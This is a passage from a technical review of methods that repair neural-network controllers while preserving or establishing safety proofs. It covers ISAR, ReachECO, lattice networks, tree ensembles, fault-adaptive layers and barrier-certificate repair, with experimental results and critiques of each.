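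Few of the vehicle's repairs are proved safe. The number of verified regions rose by 32, so at most 32 of the 730 repaired regions have a proof. Mountain Car had a lower repair rate but far more proved repairs. Its number of verified regions rose by 103, and at least 102 of those regions had been failing before.

The repair also did some damage in Mountain Car. ISAR repaired 123 of the 523 failing regions, which should leave 400, but 410 regions fail afterward. ISAR lost no verified region, so the ten additional failures must come from the 11 unproven regions, which it doesn't protect. The controller had no known failures in those regions before the repair.

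On the vehicle, the lack of protection did less harm than the loss of nine regions suggests. The 166 failing regions were all left over from the original 896, so none of the nine contains a known failure. Verisig could no longer prove the nine safe, which matters to an owner who needs the proof, but the vehicle may behave just as well in those regions as before.

### Why Mountain Car was harder to repair

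The vehicle's failures were mild. On average, the worst run in a failing region came only 0.24 m too close to the pipe, and turning away slightly earlier would be enough to fix it. In Mountain Car, a car that never learned to back up must behave quite differently, and Lu and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that this requires changing the weights in a very specific direction. They also argue that success from different starting states requires more dissimilar behaviour in Mountain Car than in the vehicle's task, so one network has more trouble producing all of it.

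Protection explains only part of the low repair rate, which rose only to 36.1% without it. The search may not have moved far enough from the original network. Each random change has a standard deviation of 0.01, so if ISAR kept all 100 changes for a region, a typical weight would move by about 0.1. Some starting states may also be in the losing set, where no controller could reach the goal in time. Neither paper separates these states from those that the search failed to repair.

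Using two networks would avoid much of the conflict. The owner could keep the original network for runs that start in a verified region and use the network repaired without protection for runs that start in a failing one. In Mountain Car, this would keep all 366 proofs and repair 189 regions instead of 123. The owner would need to know the starting state, and neither paper tests this approach. Lu and colleagues mention using a separate network for each region but decide against it because of the memory and computation required. Two networks with a few hundred parameters each would need little of either.

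### Comparison with other methods

The 2024 experiments compared ISAR only with simpler versions of itself. One replaced annealing with gradient ascent, which changes the weights in the direction that raises the score fastest. This version made no progress on either system, because every step size tried caused at least one protected run to fail.

The 2025 paper keeps the same algorithm and adds outside methods. Two of them, STLGym and F-MDP, use reinforcement learning with the robustness value as the reward. This value depends on the whole run, so STLGym stores earlier states, while F-MDP adds a label to the current state, such as whether the car has gained enough momentum. Lu and colleagues tried each with three standard learning algorithms. The table shows the share of failing regions repaired.

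| Method | Underwater vehicle | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| STLGym with A2C | 81.3% | 11.1% |
| STLGym with PPO | 69.5% | 6.5% |
| STLGym with SAC | Almost no change | 23.9% |
| F-MDP with A2C | 70.5% | 11.5% |
| F-MDP with PPO | 80.2% | 6.5% |
| F-MDP with SAC | Almost no change | 27.3% |
| ISAR | 81.4% | 23.5% |

SAC repaired slightly more of Mountain Car than ISAR, but lost 89.1% of the regions verified before the repair. On the underwater vehicle, A2C and PPO lost proofs in the regions farthest from the failures, probably because they trained only on runs that started in failing states. However, F-MDP with either algorithm greatly increased the total number of verified regions, and an owner might prefer that to keeping all of the original 141.

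Two other methods learn from corrected runs. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) starts from a network paired with a safety controller that takes over when it predicts danger. Frequent switching between the two can make the system perform badly, so the method retrains the network on the safety controller's data while changing the network as little as possible. NNRepLayer, from *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, changes one layer to keep the outputs within safe limits and the training error low. It was designed for a powered ankle prosthesis, where the limits apply to individual outputs, for example to how fast the control signal changes.

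Lu and colleagues generated the corrected runs for both methods with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the system. In Mountain Car, the planner found successful runs from only two of the failing starting states, which gave 220 training examples. Zhou and colleagues' method then repaired 6.7% of the failing regions and NNRepLayer repaired 4.8%, while each lost around 90% of the verified regions. With so little data, this comparison mainly tests the planner. On the vehicle, where the planner provided 14,130 examples, neither method lost a verified region, but both repaired fewer failing regions than ISAR.

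Lu and colleagues also tested a shield, which leaves the network alone and overrides its actions when a predicted run looks unsafe. On the vehicle, the shield prevented failures from 26.6% of the failing starting states, but errors in its predictions caused failures from 4.9% of the successful ones. None of these methods was designed to preserve proofs, so ISAR's advantage in preserving them is unsurprising.

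### The cost of proof

The repair itself took ISAR 26 minutes for the vehicle and 6 minutes for Mountain Car. Without protection, it took 27 seconds for the vehicle and 15 seconds for Mountain Car, because the search did not have to simulate every protected run after each change.

Verification took much longer. Verisig needed an average of 6 minutes per region for the vehicle and 33 minutes for Mountain Car, where the runs are longer. One pass over all the regions takes about 200 processor-hours for the vehicle and nearly 500 for Mountain Car, although many processors can share the work. ISAR needs two passes, one before the repair and one after. It doesn't verify each change during the search, so a protected region could pass all its simulations and still fail verification after the repair. This didn't happen in either study, but Lu and colleagues suggest simulating more runs from that region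 or increasing λ if it does.

The number of regions is the main obstacle to larger systems. Repair time grows with the square of that number, because more regions may need repair and each repair attempt must protect more regions. Both examples vary only two quantities in the starting state. A system with six such quantities, each divided into 20 intervals, would have 64 million regions. At 6 minutes per region, a single verification pass would take about 730 processor-years.

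Larger regions would reduce this number but make proofs harder to obtain, because Verisig must cover more states at once and its over-approximation grows. Nearly half of the vehicle's regions were unproven before the repair, though they had no known failures. A failed proof also gives ISAR no information about what to change, whereas Kresse and colleagues use failed proofs to derive constraints for the repair.

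## Cruise-control and docking controllers: repair that proves the whole system safe

ISAR has to simulate every protected run again after each change, because changing one weight of an ordinary network can alter its output in every state. A designer can avoid much of this work by choosing a controller in which each part acts only in its own region. A repair can then change only the part that acts where the failure happens. Researchers have tried this with networks built from minima and maxima, with sets of decision trees, and with grids that have one action per cell.

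### One row of weights per region

Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, use a two-level lattice network. It computes several linear functions of the state, takes the smallest value in each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima. With four functions in two groups, it computes

output = max(min(ℓ₁, ℓ₂), min(ℓ₃, ℓ₄)).

The output always equals one of the functions, and each function has its own row of weights and its own bias. Finding the function responsible for a fault therefore takes a single evaluation of the network. If the four values at the failing state are 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the minima are 0.5 and 0.2. The larger is 0.5, so ℓ₁ produced the action.

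Suppose the car should have steered the other way, and a repair lowers ℓ₁ to −1. The minima are now −1 and 0.2, so the network outputs ℓ₃ and the correction has no effect. The method therefore first finds the smallest change to the active row that keeps the next state out of the forbidden region. It then finds the smallest change to the other rows that makes the network output the corrected row's value, here by lowering ℓ₃ to −1 or less. Both problems are convex, so standard solvers can solve them quickly.

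The repair must also protect a set of starting states that a verifier has already proved safe. If the first step moves the state by at most β, and each later step is at most L times as long as the one before, the state moves at most

β(1 + L + L² + … + L^T)

within T steps. Limits on the size of the weights keep this total below the distance to the forbidden region.

To test the method, Santa Cruz and colleagues recorded 1,850 actions of a conventional controller for a four-wheel car and altered 25 of them to steer the car into the forbidden region. They trained a lattice network on this data and repaired it at one failing state. Solving the two repair problems took 1.89 and 6.53 seconds, and the car then stayed out of the region in a 50-step simulation.

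The example is only weak evidence that the method protects earlier successes, though. The car moves at 0.3 m/s and makes 100 decisions a second, so it travels about 2 cm in the seven steps the guarantee covers. The protected states are 3.25 m from the forbidden region, so no controller could have made them unsafe in that time. The published numbers are also hard to reconcile with the method's limits. The repaired row has a bias of −9.78, which alone contributes 0.098 to β, more than the limit of 0.0865. With this row, the car turns at about 10 radians per second, which at its speed is a circle of radius 3 cm.

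The method also looks only one step ahead, so the corrected action could lead into the losing set, the states from which a later violation is unavoidable. Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest alternating repairs with model checking to find the next failing state. But their conditions are stricter than necessary, so the solver may find no repair even where one exists.

### Changing only the leaves that a fault reaches

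A decision tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether the speed is below 10, and ends at a leaf that holds a score for each action. A tree ensemble adds up the scores from many trees and takes the action with the highest total. Each state reaches only one leaf per tree, so a repair for that state can leave all the other leaves unchanged.

In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues repair such controllers in a loop. A testing program looks for unsafe runs, and an analysis program finds the decision in each run that could take the system from a safe state into the losing set. A solver then finds the smallest change to the leaf scores that makes the controller choose a different action in each of those safe states. If no such change exists, because several of the states share all their leaves, the method adds a tree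 that tells them apart.

Suppose a state reaches a leaf in the first tree that scores braking at 0.3 and coasting at 0.5, and a leaf in the second that scores them at 0.2 and 0.4. Coasting wins by 0.9 to 0.5. Lowering the first leaf's coasting score to just below 0.1 makes braking win. Another state might reach the same leaf in the first tree but a leaf in the second that scores braking at 0.2 and coasting at 0.25. The change makes the controller brake in that state too, which may correct an undiscovered fault or cause a new one.

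The shared leaves mostly helped in the experiments. Cascioli and colleagues compared their method with penalty trees, each of which rules out only one action in one state. The table shows four of their problems. "Unsafe" is the share of starting states from which the controller could fail.

| Problem | Unsafe before | Unsafe after repair | Unsafe with penalty trees | Runs reaching the goal, before and after repair |
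|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 22.4% | 0% | 22.4% | 77.6%, 100% |
| Truck on a one-way line | 100% | 1.2% | 95.3% | 0%, 98.8% |
| Aircraft-parts logistics | 100% | 0% | 100% | 69.4%, 100% |
| Stacking eight blocks | 1.3% | 0% | 0.9% | 91.8%, 37.3% |

In the last problem, the repaired controller avoided failure but often went round in circles without finishing. Safety alone is a weak requirement, because a controller can often meet it without doing its task.

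Cascioli and colleagues prove that the loop ends with a safe controller if there are finitely many states, a safe controller exists for every starting state, and time and memory are unlimited. In practice, a verifier proved the repaired controller safe in six of the 21 problems they list. It ran out of memory on all three problems with continuous states, including the car problem.

### One action per cell

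The network is one reason continuous systems are hard to verify. A verifier has to over-approximate both the plant's motion and the network's output for a range of states, and each error enlarges the other. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the margin of error for the network's output grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth.

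They avoid the problem by dividing the states into cells before training. An extra layer at the network's input replaces each state with the borders of its cell, so every state in a cell gets the same action. The verifier can therefore compute the network's exact output by running it once per cell, whatever the network's size or design, and the only remaining error comes from the plant's motion.

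*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) goes further and replaces the network's multiplications with lookup tables. The controller first compares each input with a list of thresholds. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 m, a gap of 25 m becomes the bits 1, 1, 0. Each table in the next layer takes six bits and returns one, so it has 2⁶ = 64 entries. After two such layers, the controller counts the ones and looks up the action for that count. Training uses approximate gradients to set the table entries and choose which bits each table reads.

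The thresholds divide the states into a grid, and every state in a cell produces the same bits and therefore the same action. On four of five simulated robots, these controllers scored about as well as standard networks. On the fifth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, their median score was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for standard networks.

### How ReachECO repairs a controller

ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, is named after engineering change orders, which are small corrections to a finished circuit design. It first computes reachable boxes step by step, splitting each box at the cell borders so that a single action applies throughout each piece. A box fails if its action could lead to an unsafe state at or before the next decision, or to a state already known to be losing.

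For each failing box, ReachECO looks for another action that is safe for one step. If there is none, it goes back to the box's predecessor and looks for actions that keep the system safe for two steps, then three, and so on. Each successful search produces a constraint listing all the safe continuations found. A solver then chooses one action per cell to satisfy every constraint, preferring actions close to the original ones. The verifier resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

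A small braking example shows the whole procedure. The car's state is its gap and speed, both whole numbers, and each state has its own cell. At each step, braking lowers the speed by 1 and coasting keeps it the same, then the gap shrinks by the new speed. The car crashes if the gap reaches 0 or less. It starts at (7, 3), a gap of 7 and a speed of 3, and the original controller always coasts.

| Check | Run | Failing state | Change |
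|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 3) → (4, 3) → (1, 3) → crash | (1, 3) | Brake at (4, 3) and (2, 2) |
| 2 | (7, 3) → (4, 3) → (2, 2) → (1, 1) → crash | (1, 1) | Brake at (1, 1) |
| 3 | (7, 3) → (4, 3) → (2, 2) → (1, 1) → (1, 0) → (1, 0) | None | None |

In the first check, braking at (1, 3) would also cause a crash, so ReachECO records that state as losing and steps back to (4, 3). Coasting from there leads to the losing state, but braking leads to (2, 2) and braking again leads to (1, 1), which gives the required two safe steps. In the second check, the car still crashes one step later, and a single change corrects this. In the third check, the car stops at (1, 0) and stays there. The states reached are the same as in the previous step, so the controller is safe forever.

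Now suppose that the car must not stop at a gap of 2, where there is a tram crossing, that (2, 2) and (2, 1) share a cell, and that some runs start at (3, 1). After the first repair, the controller brakes in the shared cell, so a car that starts at (3, 1) coasts to (2, 1), brakes and stops on the crossing. To avoid stopping there, the car would have to coast at (2, 1), but the controller must still brake in that cell for the runs through (2, 2). ReachECO resolves the conflict by stepping the newer constraint back to (3, 1), where braking stops the car before the crossing. If all the constraints in a conflict already begin at the starting states, ReachECO can't step any of them back further and returns "unknown".

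The finished patch is a small circuit that runs in parallel with the original controller and adds no delay. The controller has already compared each input with its thresholds, so the patch can identify a repaired cell by checking at most two bits per input. It then looks up a correction and adds it to the count of ones. REASSURE's patches need a gradual edge to avoid a jump in the output, but this controller's output already jumps at cell borders, so the patch can stop exactly there. Unlike the shield tested on the underwater vehicle, the patch doesn't have to predict anything during operation.

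### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about ReachECO:

- **Soundness.** If ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the starting region reaches an unsafe state within the certified number of steps, or ever if the boxes stopped spreading. This assumes that the computed boxes contain every state the real system can reach.
- **Termination.** ReachECO always stops if the numbers of cells, candidate actions and time steps are finite and the solver finds a joint choice of actions whenever one exists. Each failure adds a constraint that the current controller violates, and there are only finitely many controllers to rule out.
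- **Relative completeness.** If some controller on the same grid would pass verification, and the search tries that controller's actions, ReachECO returns a safe controller. This needs the same assumptions as termination.

Termination gives no useful time limit. With 12 possible actions in each of 100 cells, there are about 10^108 controllers.

An "unknown" result doesn't mean that no repair exists, because completeness depends on the verifier and on the list of actions. A safe controller may fail verification because the boxes are too large. ReachECO also records a box as losing when every action on its list fails, so with a short list it can reject states that some other action would keep safe. Trying every action would remove this second problem, but Kresse and colleagues call such a search largely aspirational.

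None of the theorems guarantees that the repair is as small as possible. The solver searches for the closest joint choice for up to 60 seconds, then returns the best one found.

### Cruise control with and without the losing set

The cruise-control task comes from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024). The car ahead moves at a constant speed, and the controller reads the gap and the relative speed ten times a second. It can brake at up to 100 m/s², roughly ten times as hard as a real car. At a closing speed of v, the losing set contains every gap of v²/200 or less.

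Kresse and colleagues trained five lookup-table controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for all time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. About 490 points of that rise come from avoiding the 2,000-point penalty for each crash, and most of the rest is probably ordinary reward that the controllers had missed in the runs that crashed.

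The time required depended on what the search knew about the losing set. These are average times for starting gaps of up to 30 m:

| Information available to the search | Verification and repair |
|---|---|
| Only that a collision is unsafe | 163 s |
| The same, but it records losing states as it finds them | 29 s |
| Some losing states, computed beforehand | 11 s |
| It records losing states and tries only full braking | 5 s |
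| The exact formula | 3 s |

With gaps of up to 100 m, the general search had to look at least 11 steps ahead. This made it infeasible, because 11 candidate actions per step give about 285 billion 11-step sequences. Only the last two versions in the table could handle the larger region. One uses the formula, and the other relies on an engineer knowing that full braking is the best response. For a plant without such an obvious emergency action, the 163-second version better indicates how the method would scale.

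### Comparison with retraining

Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with several methods on the larger region. Two of these methods retrain the controller on the failures that a verifier finds, along with safe actions from the original controller, and repeat until the proof succeeds. One uses Tian and colleagues' verifier, BBReach, on the lookup-table controllers. The other uses Teuber and colleagues' verifier, NCubeV, on an ordinary ReLU network. NCubeV needs a set of actions already proved safe for each state, so it only has to check that the network's actions stay within that set.

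| Method | Knows the losing set | Proved safe | Time | States with a changed action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Retraining with BBReach | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Retraining with NCubeV | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE patches | Yes | No | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
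| STLGym | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The clearest comparison is between ReachECO and retraining with BBReach, because both started from the same controllers. Retraining changed the action in almost every state, and its average change was nine times as large as ReachECO's.

The other comparisons are less fair. Before repair, the ReLU network crashed in 12.7% of runs and the lookup-table controllers in 24.6% on average, so the network needed less correction. The share of changed states counts any difference above one millionth, which makes retraining look worse than it may be in practice. The average change in the actions was no larger for retraining with NCubeV than for ReachECO. REASSURE made the smallest change, but NCubeV can't check a network with such patches, so nobody knows whether the result is safe.

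STLGym, the reinforcement-learning method that Lu and colleagues compared with ISAR, comes from *Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson, 2022). Kresse and colleagues used it to retrain the ReLU network five times, each for another 200,000 steps, as long as the original training. The STLGym reward at each step was the smallest gap so far. The results were unstable, and in some runs the original reward fell sharply. They tested ten versions of the network from each run, and all of them still crashed from some starting states close to the losing set.

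### Docking a spacecraft and steering past obstacles

In the docking task, a 12 kg spacecraft starts 70 to 120 m from the dock along each of two axes. It must keep its speed below 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre between it and the dock. The controller reads two positions and two speeds, and its thresholds divide the space of these inputs into nearly 690 million cells. The verifier needed more than 850 steps before every box of states had reached the dock. In a 2025 competition, no entry could certify even a smaller starting region for a shorter time.

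ReachECO took 15 to 65 minutes to certify all three controllers that Kresse and colleagues trained. The suggested replacement actions came from a simple backup controller that steers toward the dock at 0.15 m/s.

| Controller | Safe runs from the starting region, before repair | Cells changed | Lookup tables added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | About 6,400 |

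The 3,309 changed cells are less than a thousandth of one percent of the grid, and most are near the dock. But the patch nearly doubles the size of the third controller's circuit, which originally had about 6,900 lookup tables. A simpler approach, patching every safe cell whose action might lead to a violation, would have added at least 120,000 lookup tables because it would also cover cells that the spacecraft never reaches.

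The second controller passed without any changes, although it failed in 4.4% of runs that started on a circle 130 m from the dock. The proof covers only runs from the specified region, so a spacecraft that arrives from outside it may still go too fast.

In the third task, a simulated car has to steer past two obstacles. The original controller caused no violations in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 of the grid's 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification.

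The sampled runs almost never visited some of the repaired cells. A thousand successful runs show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of runs fail, so those cells may still contain a rare failure. The danger may also exist only in the verifier's over-approximation. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and don't report searching those cells for a real crash. If the danger isn't real, the repair changed good behaviour just to make the proof succeed. An owner who needs the proof may accept this for 39 cells, but a less precise verifier would require more such changes.

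### What the proof depends on

ReachECO can't repair an ordinary ReLU network. The owner would have to train a new controller with one action per cell, and the HalfCheetah result suggests that such controllers sometimes perform worse. The method is therefore more useful to a designer who expects to need repairs than to someone who already has a faulty network.

The three tasks have only two to four state variables. With ten variables and as many thresholds as in the docking task, the grid would have about 10^22 cells. ReachECO works only on cells that the system may reach, but with more variables the boxes also grow faster, and so does the number of continuations to search. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more variables the most important remaining challenge.

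The proofs by Kresse and colleagues also hold only if the equations of motion are right. In the cruise-control task, the car ahead never changes speed, and the controlled car accelerates exactly as commanded. The proofs therefore don't rule out a collision if the car ahead brakes.

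## Damaged actuators and new obstacles: repair when the system has changed

A controller can become unsafe because the system it controls or its surroundings have changed. A spacecraft's reaction wheel (a motor-driven flywheel that turns the craft) may wear out and deliver half its usual torque, or someone may leave a crate in a robot's path.

The braking network that stopped the car in time on a dry road but not on a wet one is an example. Training put no mistake into its weights, so comparing failing runs with passing ones can't reveal one. The old passing runs also come from the system before it changed. Localisation here therefore means finding the part of the network that is best to adapt. If the road may dry again, the owner will want to be able to undo the adaptation.

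### Which layers to adapt

In image classifiers, the best layers to retrain depend on what has changed. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that for corrupted images, retraining only the early layers can work better than retraining the whole network. Choosing the layers automatically also worked better than retraining the whole network, but not as well as the best choice made by hand.

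Some controllers that adapt while running change only the last layer. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, trained a network on 12 minutes of drone flights in six wind conditions. In flight, the controller adjusts only the coefficients that combine the network's outputs, to suit the current wind. Tracking was 66% better on average than with a standard nonlinear controller, and 35% to 42% better than with two adaptive ones. O'Connell and colleagues argue that adapting a whole network on board would be too slow for a control loop that runs about 100 times a second, and could produce unpredictable outputs that make the drone unstable.

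Later work weakens both objections. He, Choudhary and Shi (2024), in *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees*, adapted every layer of a network on a real drone in strong wind and outperformed a range of other methods by 19% to 39%. *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control* (2023) describes a similar progression in theory, from methods that updated the last layer of a deep network continuously and the other layers in occasional batches to newer ones that derive an update for every layer from a stability proof.

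### Choosing a layer by its average causal effect

Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, update a single layer, which can lie anywhere in the network. They describe the system as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)Λu + d.

Here x is the state, u the commands to the actuators and d an outside disturbance. The designer must know the functions f and g, which describe the healthy system. The matrix Λ is unknown to the controller. It holds the effectiveness of each actuator, which is 1 for a healthy actuator and 0.5 for one at half strength.

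The command is the sum of an ordinary controller's output, designed for the healthy system, and a correction from a neural network. If a wheel delivers only half the commanded torque and 0.04 newton-metres are needed, the ordinary controller outputs 0.04 and the network has to add another 0.04. The network learns this correction from simulated faults, for which a formula gives the right value.

To choose a layer, Taheri and colleagues simulate faults that the training did not include. They run each simulation with the trained weights and again with small random numbers added to one layer's weights. The layer's average causal effect (ACE) is the resulting change in the tracking error e, the difference between the actual and the desired state:

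ACE = (average size of e with the random numbers) − (average size of e without them).

If the average error is 0.020 with the trained weights, 0.023 with noise in layer 2 and 0.018 with noise in layer 4, the effects are +0.003 and −0.002. The method picks the layer with the lowest effect, here layer 4.

This score may be a poor guide to which weights to adapt, because the noise is as likely to raise a weight as to lower it. Suppose the error is 1 − w for some weight w. Raising w by 0.5 would lower the error by 0.5, so the weight is worth adapting. But if the noise adds 0.1 half the time and subtracts 0.1 the other half, the average error doesn't change and the ACE is 0. For small changes, the score depends on the curvature of the error, not its slope. The updates during operation follow the slope, so a score based on gradients might suit them better.

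### The update and its stability proof

While the system runs, the weights W of the chosen layer change according to

dW/dt = Γδzᵀ − γW.

The vector z is the layer's input, and Γ sets the learning rate. The vector δ is the tracking error passed back through the later layers, as in ordinary gradient training, so the update needs no information about which actuator failed. The last term is a leak that stops the weights from growing without limit by pulling them towards zero rather than towards their trained values. During a long period with little error, the layer would therefore slowly lose what it had learned, until the error grew large enough to offset the leak.

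The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and is zero only when all the errors are zero:

V = ½eᵀPe + ½tr(W̃ᵀΓ⁻¹W̃).

P is a fixed matrix that weights the different parts of the tracking error, and W̃ is the difference between the current weights and a set of ideal ones. Wrong weights can make V rise. The update adds a term to dV/dt that cancels this effect, as long as a linear approximation of the network is accurate. What remains is

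dV/dt ≤ −αV + c,

where α is positive and c collects the leftovers: the network's approximation error, the effect of the leak and the error of the linear approximation. With α = 0.5 and c = 0.01, V falls whenever it is above 0.02. The tracking error therefore shrinks exponentially until it is within a fixed band, and it stays there. Control engineers call this uniform ultimate boundedness.

The guarantee requires strong assumptions. A single constant set of ideal weights must let the network cancel the fault and the disturbance to within a bounded error, even if faults begin and end during the run. The neurons' activation functions must be smooth and bounded, which excludes ReLU. Every actuator must keep some strength, and the disturbance must act only in directions the actuators can counter. The equations also allow commands of any size, whereas a real wheel has a maximum torque.

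The proof is also circular. It assumes that the error of the linear approximation is bounded, but that error grows with the square of W̃, and a bound on W̃ is part of what the theorem is supposed to prove. *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) avoids this circularity in a related problem, where a network learns a system's equations of motion during operation. Its update includes a projection that keeps the weights inside a fixed region, and the bounds on the approximation hold throughout that region.

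The theorem applies to any layer that meets its assumptions, including the last, so it is not evidence that ACE picks the right layer. The choice of layer affects only the width of the band, which Taheri and colleagues don't calculate for their example.

### The spacecraft test

The example is a simulated spacecraft with four reaction wheels. It has to swing slightly in roll and pitch while turning steadily in yaw. One wheel loses 50% of its effectiveness from 10 to 25 seconds into the run, and another loses 75% from 20 to 50 seconds. The network has six layers, and ACE selected the fourth.

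A plot compares the tracking error when the controller updates layer 1, layer 4, layer 5 or nothing. Updating layer 4 gave the smallest error, but the paper does not report the error values. The plot also omits updating the output layer and updating the whole network, the two usual choices that the method is meant to improve on. Updating layer 4 should take less computation than updating the whole network, but layer 4 has 225 weights and the output layer has only 45. The test therefore shows that the choice between layers can matter in one fault scenario, but not that ACE beats last-layer adaptation.

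Taheri and colleagues also gave the ordinary controller an estimate of each wheel's condition. Estimating a 40% loss for the wheel that had lost 50% improved tracking, but estimating 45% for the wheel that had lost 75% made it worse. Under a second theorem, a good enough estimate narrows the band. The 45% estimate meets the theorem's condition, because the error in the estimate divided by the estimated effectiveness (0.30/0.55 ≈ 0.55) is below the true loss of 0.75. A narrower band lowers only the worst-case error, so the actual error can still rise.

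### Leaving the policy alone and adding a correction

*Perron-Frobenius Contractive Operator Matching for Data-Driven Reachable Fault Identification and Recovery* (2026) leaves the controller unchanged on a similar four-wheel spacecraft. Its method estimates the fault and adds a correction to the commands, which cut the average error from 7.48 without recovery to 0.57.

Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, also add a correction, but without identifying the fault. They freeze a policy trained by reinforcement learning and send the robot

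action = policy's action + correction.

The method uses a recording of the healthy robot's gait as its reference. At each moment, it compares the joints' current positions with their recorded positions at the same phase of the gait. It uses the differences to train a small linear model whose inputs are 2,500 random combinations of the joints' positions, speeds and recorded accelerations. One set of weights adapts quickly to brief disturbances, and another slowly accumulates lasting corrections.

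A gain controls how strongly the correction acts. It rises when the average reward stays well below its best level and otherwise decays towards zero, so the original policy takes over again when the fault goes away. On HalfCheetah without faults, adding the correction changed the average score by less than 0.5%.

The table shows average scores for moderate faults. The last column is for a policy trained on many simulated faults together with a second network that estimates which fault is present.

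| Robot and fault | Frozen policy | With correction | Change | Policy that estimates the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weaker actuators | 3,612 | 7,239 | +100% | 7,548 |
| HalfCheetah, stiffer joints | 5,093 | 7,502 | +47% | 8,810 |
| HalfCheetah, more friction | 11,958 | 19,517 | +63% | 11,738 |
| Humanoid, weaker actuators | 8,168 | 13,981 | +71% | 5,754 |
| Humanoid, stiffer joints | 10,108 | 15,282 | +51% | 7,790 |
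| Humanoid, more friction | 11,099 | 19,825 | +79% | 9,265 |

The paper's abstract gives gains of up to 66% on HalfCheetah and 53% on Humanoid, which don't match these scores. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the gains were 20% to 24%. Scores varied widely between runs. The tables leave out the undamaged robots' scores, so they don't show how much of the lost performance came back.

Under some of the most severe faults, Ant and Humanoid did worse with the correction than without it. Jayasinghe and colleagues attribute this to failures of balance and coordination that joint-by-joint corrections can't fix. A badly weakened robot may need a different gait, but this method keeps correcting it toward the healthy robot's gait. On Humanoid, the actuator and joint faults affected only the hips, knees and ankles, because comparable faults in every joint made the robot collapse almost at once, whatever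 the controller.

If a fault lasts, the method can make the slow corrections a permanent part of the controller. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest training the corrections into the policy, but in their experiments they fit a separate linear model and leave the policy's weights unchanged. They fit one model for each type and severity of fault and test it on the same fault. Fitting several faults jointly was unstable.

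The only mathematical guarantee is a limit on the size of the correction, and Jayasinghe and colleagues state that they don't prove stability. Even a small correction can make a stable system unstable, as in the lane-keeping example.

### What a barrier certificate proves

The third method deals with new obstacles. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start with two networks: the controller and a barrier certificate. The certificate computes a number B(x) for every state x, and three conditions must hold:

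1. B is at most 0 in every starting state.
2. B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
3. From every other state, one step of the controlled system leads to a state where B is at most λ times its current value, with λ between 0 and 1.

If B is at most 0 now, the third condition keeps it at most 0 at the next step, and so at every later step. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state. Unlike a proof by reachability, this proof doesn't require calculating step by step where the system can go.

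Suppose a robot on a rail moves 20% closer to its charger at each step, so a distance of x becomes 0.8x. It starts 1.5 to 2 m away and must always stay less than 5 m away. The function B(x) = x − 3 with λ = 0.8 meets all three conditions.

Now somebody puts a crate on the rail between 2.5 and 2.8 m. The robot never goes there, but B is negative at those distances, so the certificate no longer proves that the robot is safe. A new certificate, B(x) = x − 2.2, does prove it, and the controller can stay as it is. If the crate is between 1.2 and 1.4 m instead, a robot that starts at 2 m moves to 1.6 m and then to 1.28 m, where it hits the crate. No certificate can prove this controller safe, so it has to change.

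### Repairing the controller and certificate inside a box

Lv and colleagues draw a box around the new obstacle and change the two networks only inside it. By default, the box extends past the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's size, so an obstacle from 2 to 3 m gives a box from 0 to 5 m. Inside the box, the method tries three repairs in turn:

- **Certificate only.** It reuses an existing controller and the hidden layers of an existing certificate, and looks for new weights for the certificate's last layer. The conditions are linear in these weights, so a linear program can find them, as in the provable repairs of the aircraft networks.
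- **Controller and certificate together.** If no last layer meets all the conditions, the linear program finds the one with the smallest total violation. Gradient steps then change the controller to reduce that total, with a new linear program after each step.
- **Retraining inside the box.** If the joint repair runs out of time, the method trains a new controller and certificate for the box alone.

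A linear program can check only finitely many states, so the first two repairs use a grid with a safety margin. If a condition's value can change by at most 2 per metre and every state is within 0.05 m of a grid point, meeting the condition with 0.1 to spare at the grid points guarantees that it holds at every state.

The method must also check the edge of the box, because the changed controller may exit the box at states that the old one never reached and that the old certificate may not cover. Lv and colleagues compute which states the system can be in as it enters and leaves the box, and check that the certificate value satisfies a version of the third condition at each crossing.

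### Comparison with retraining

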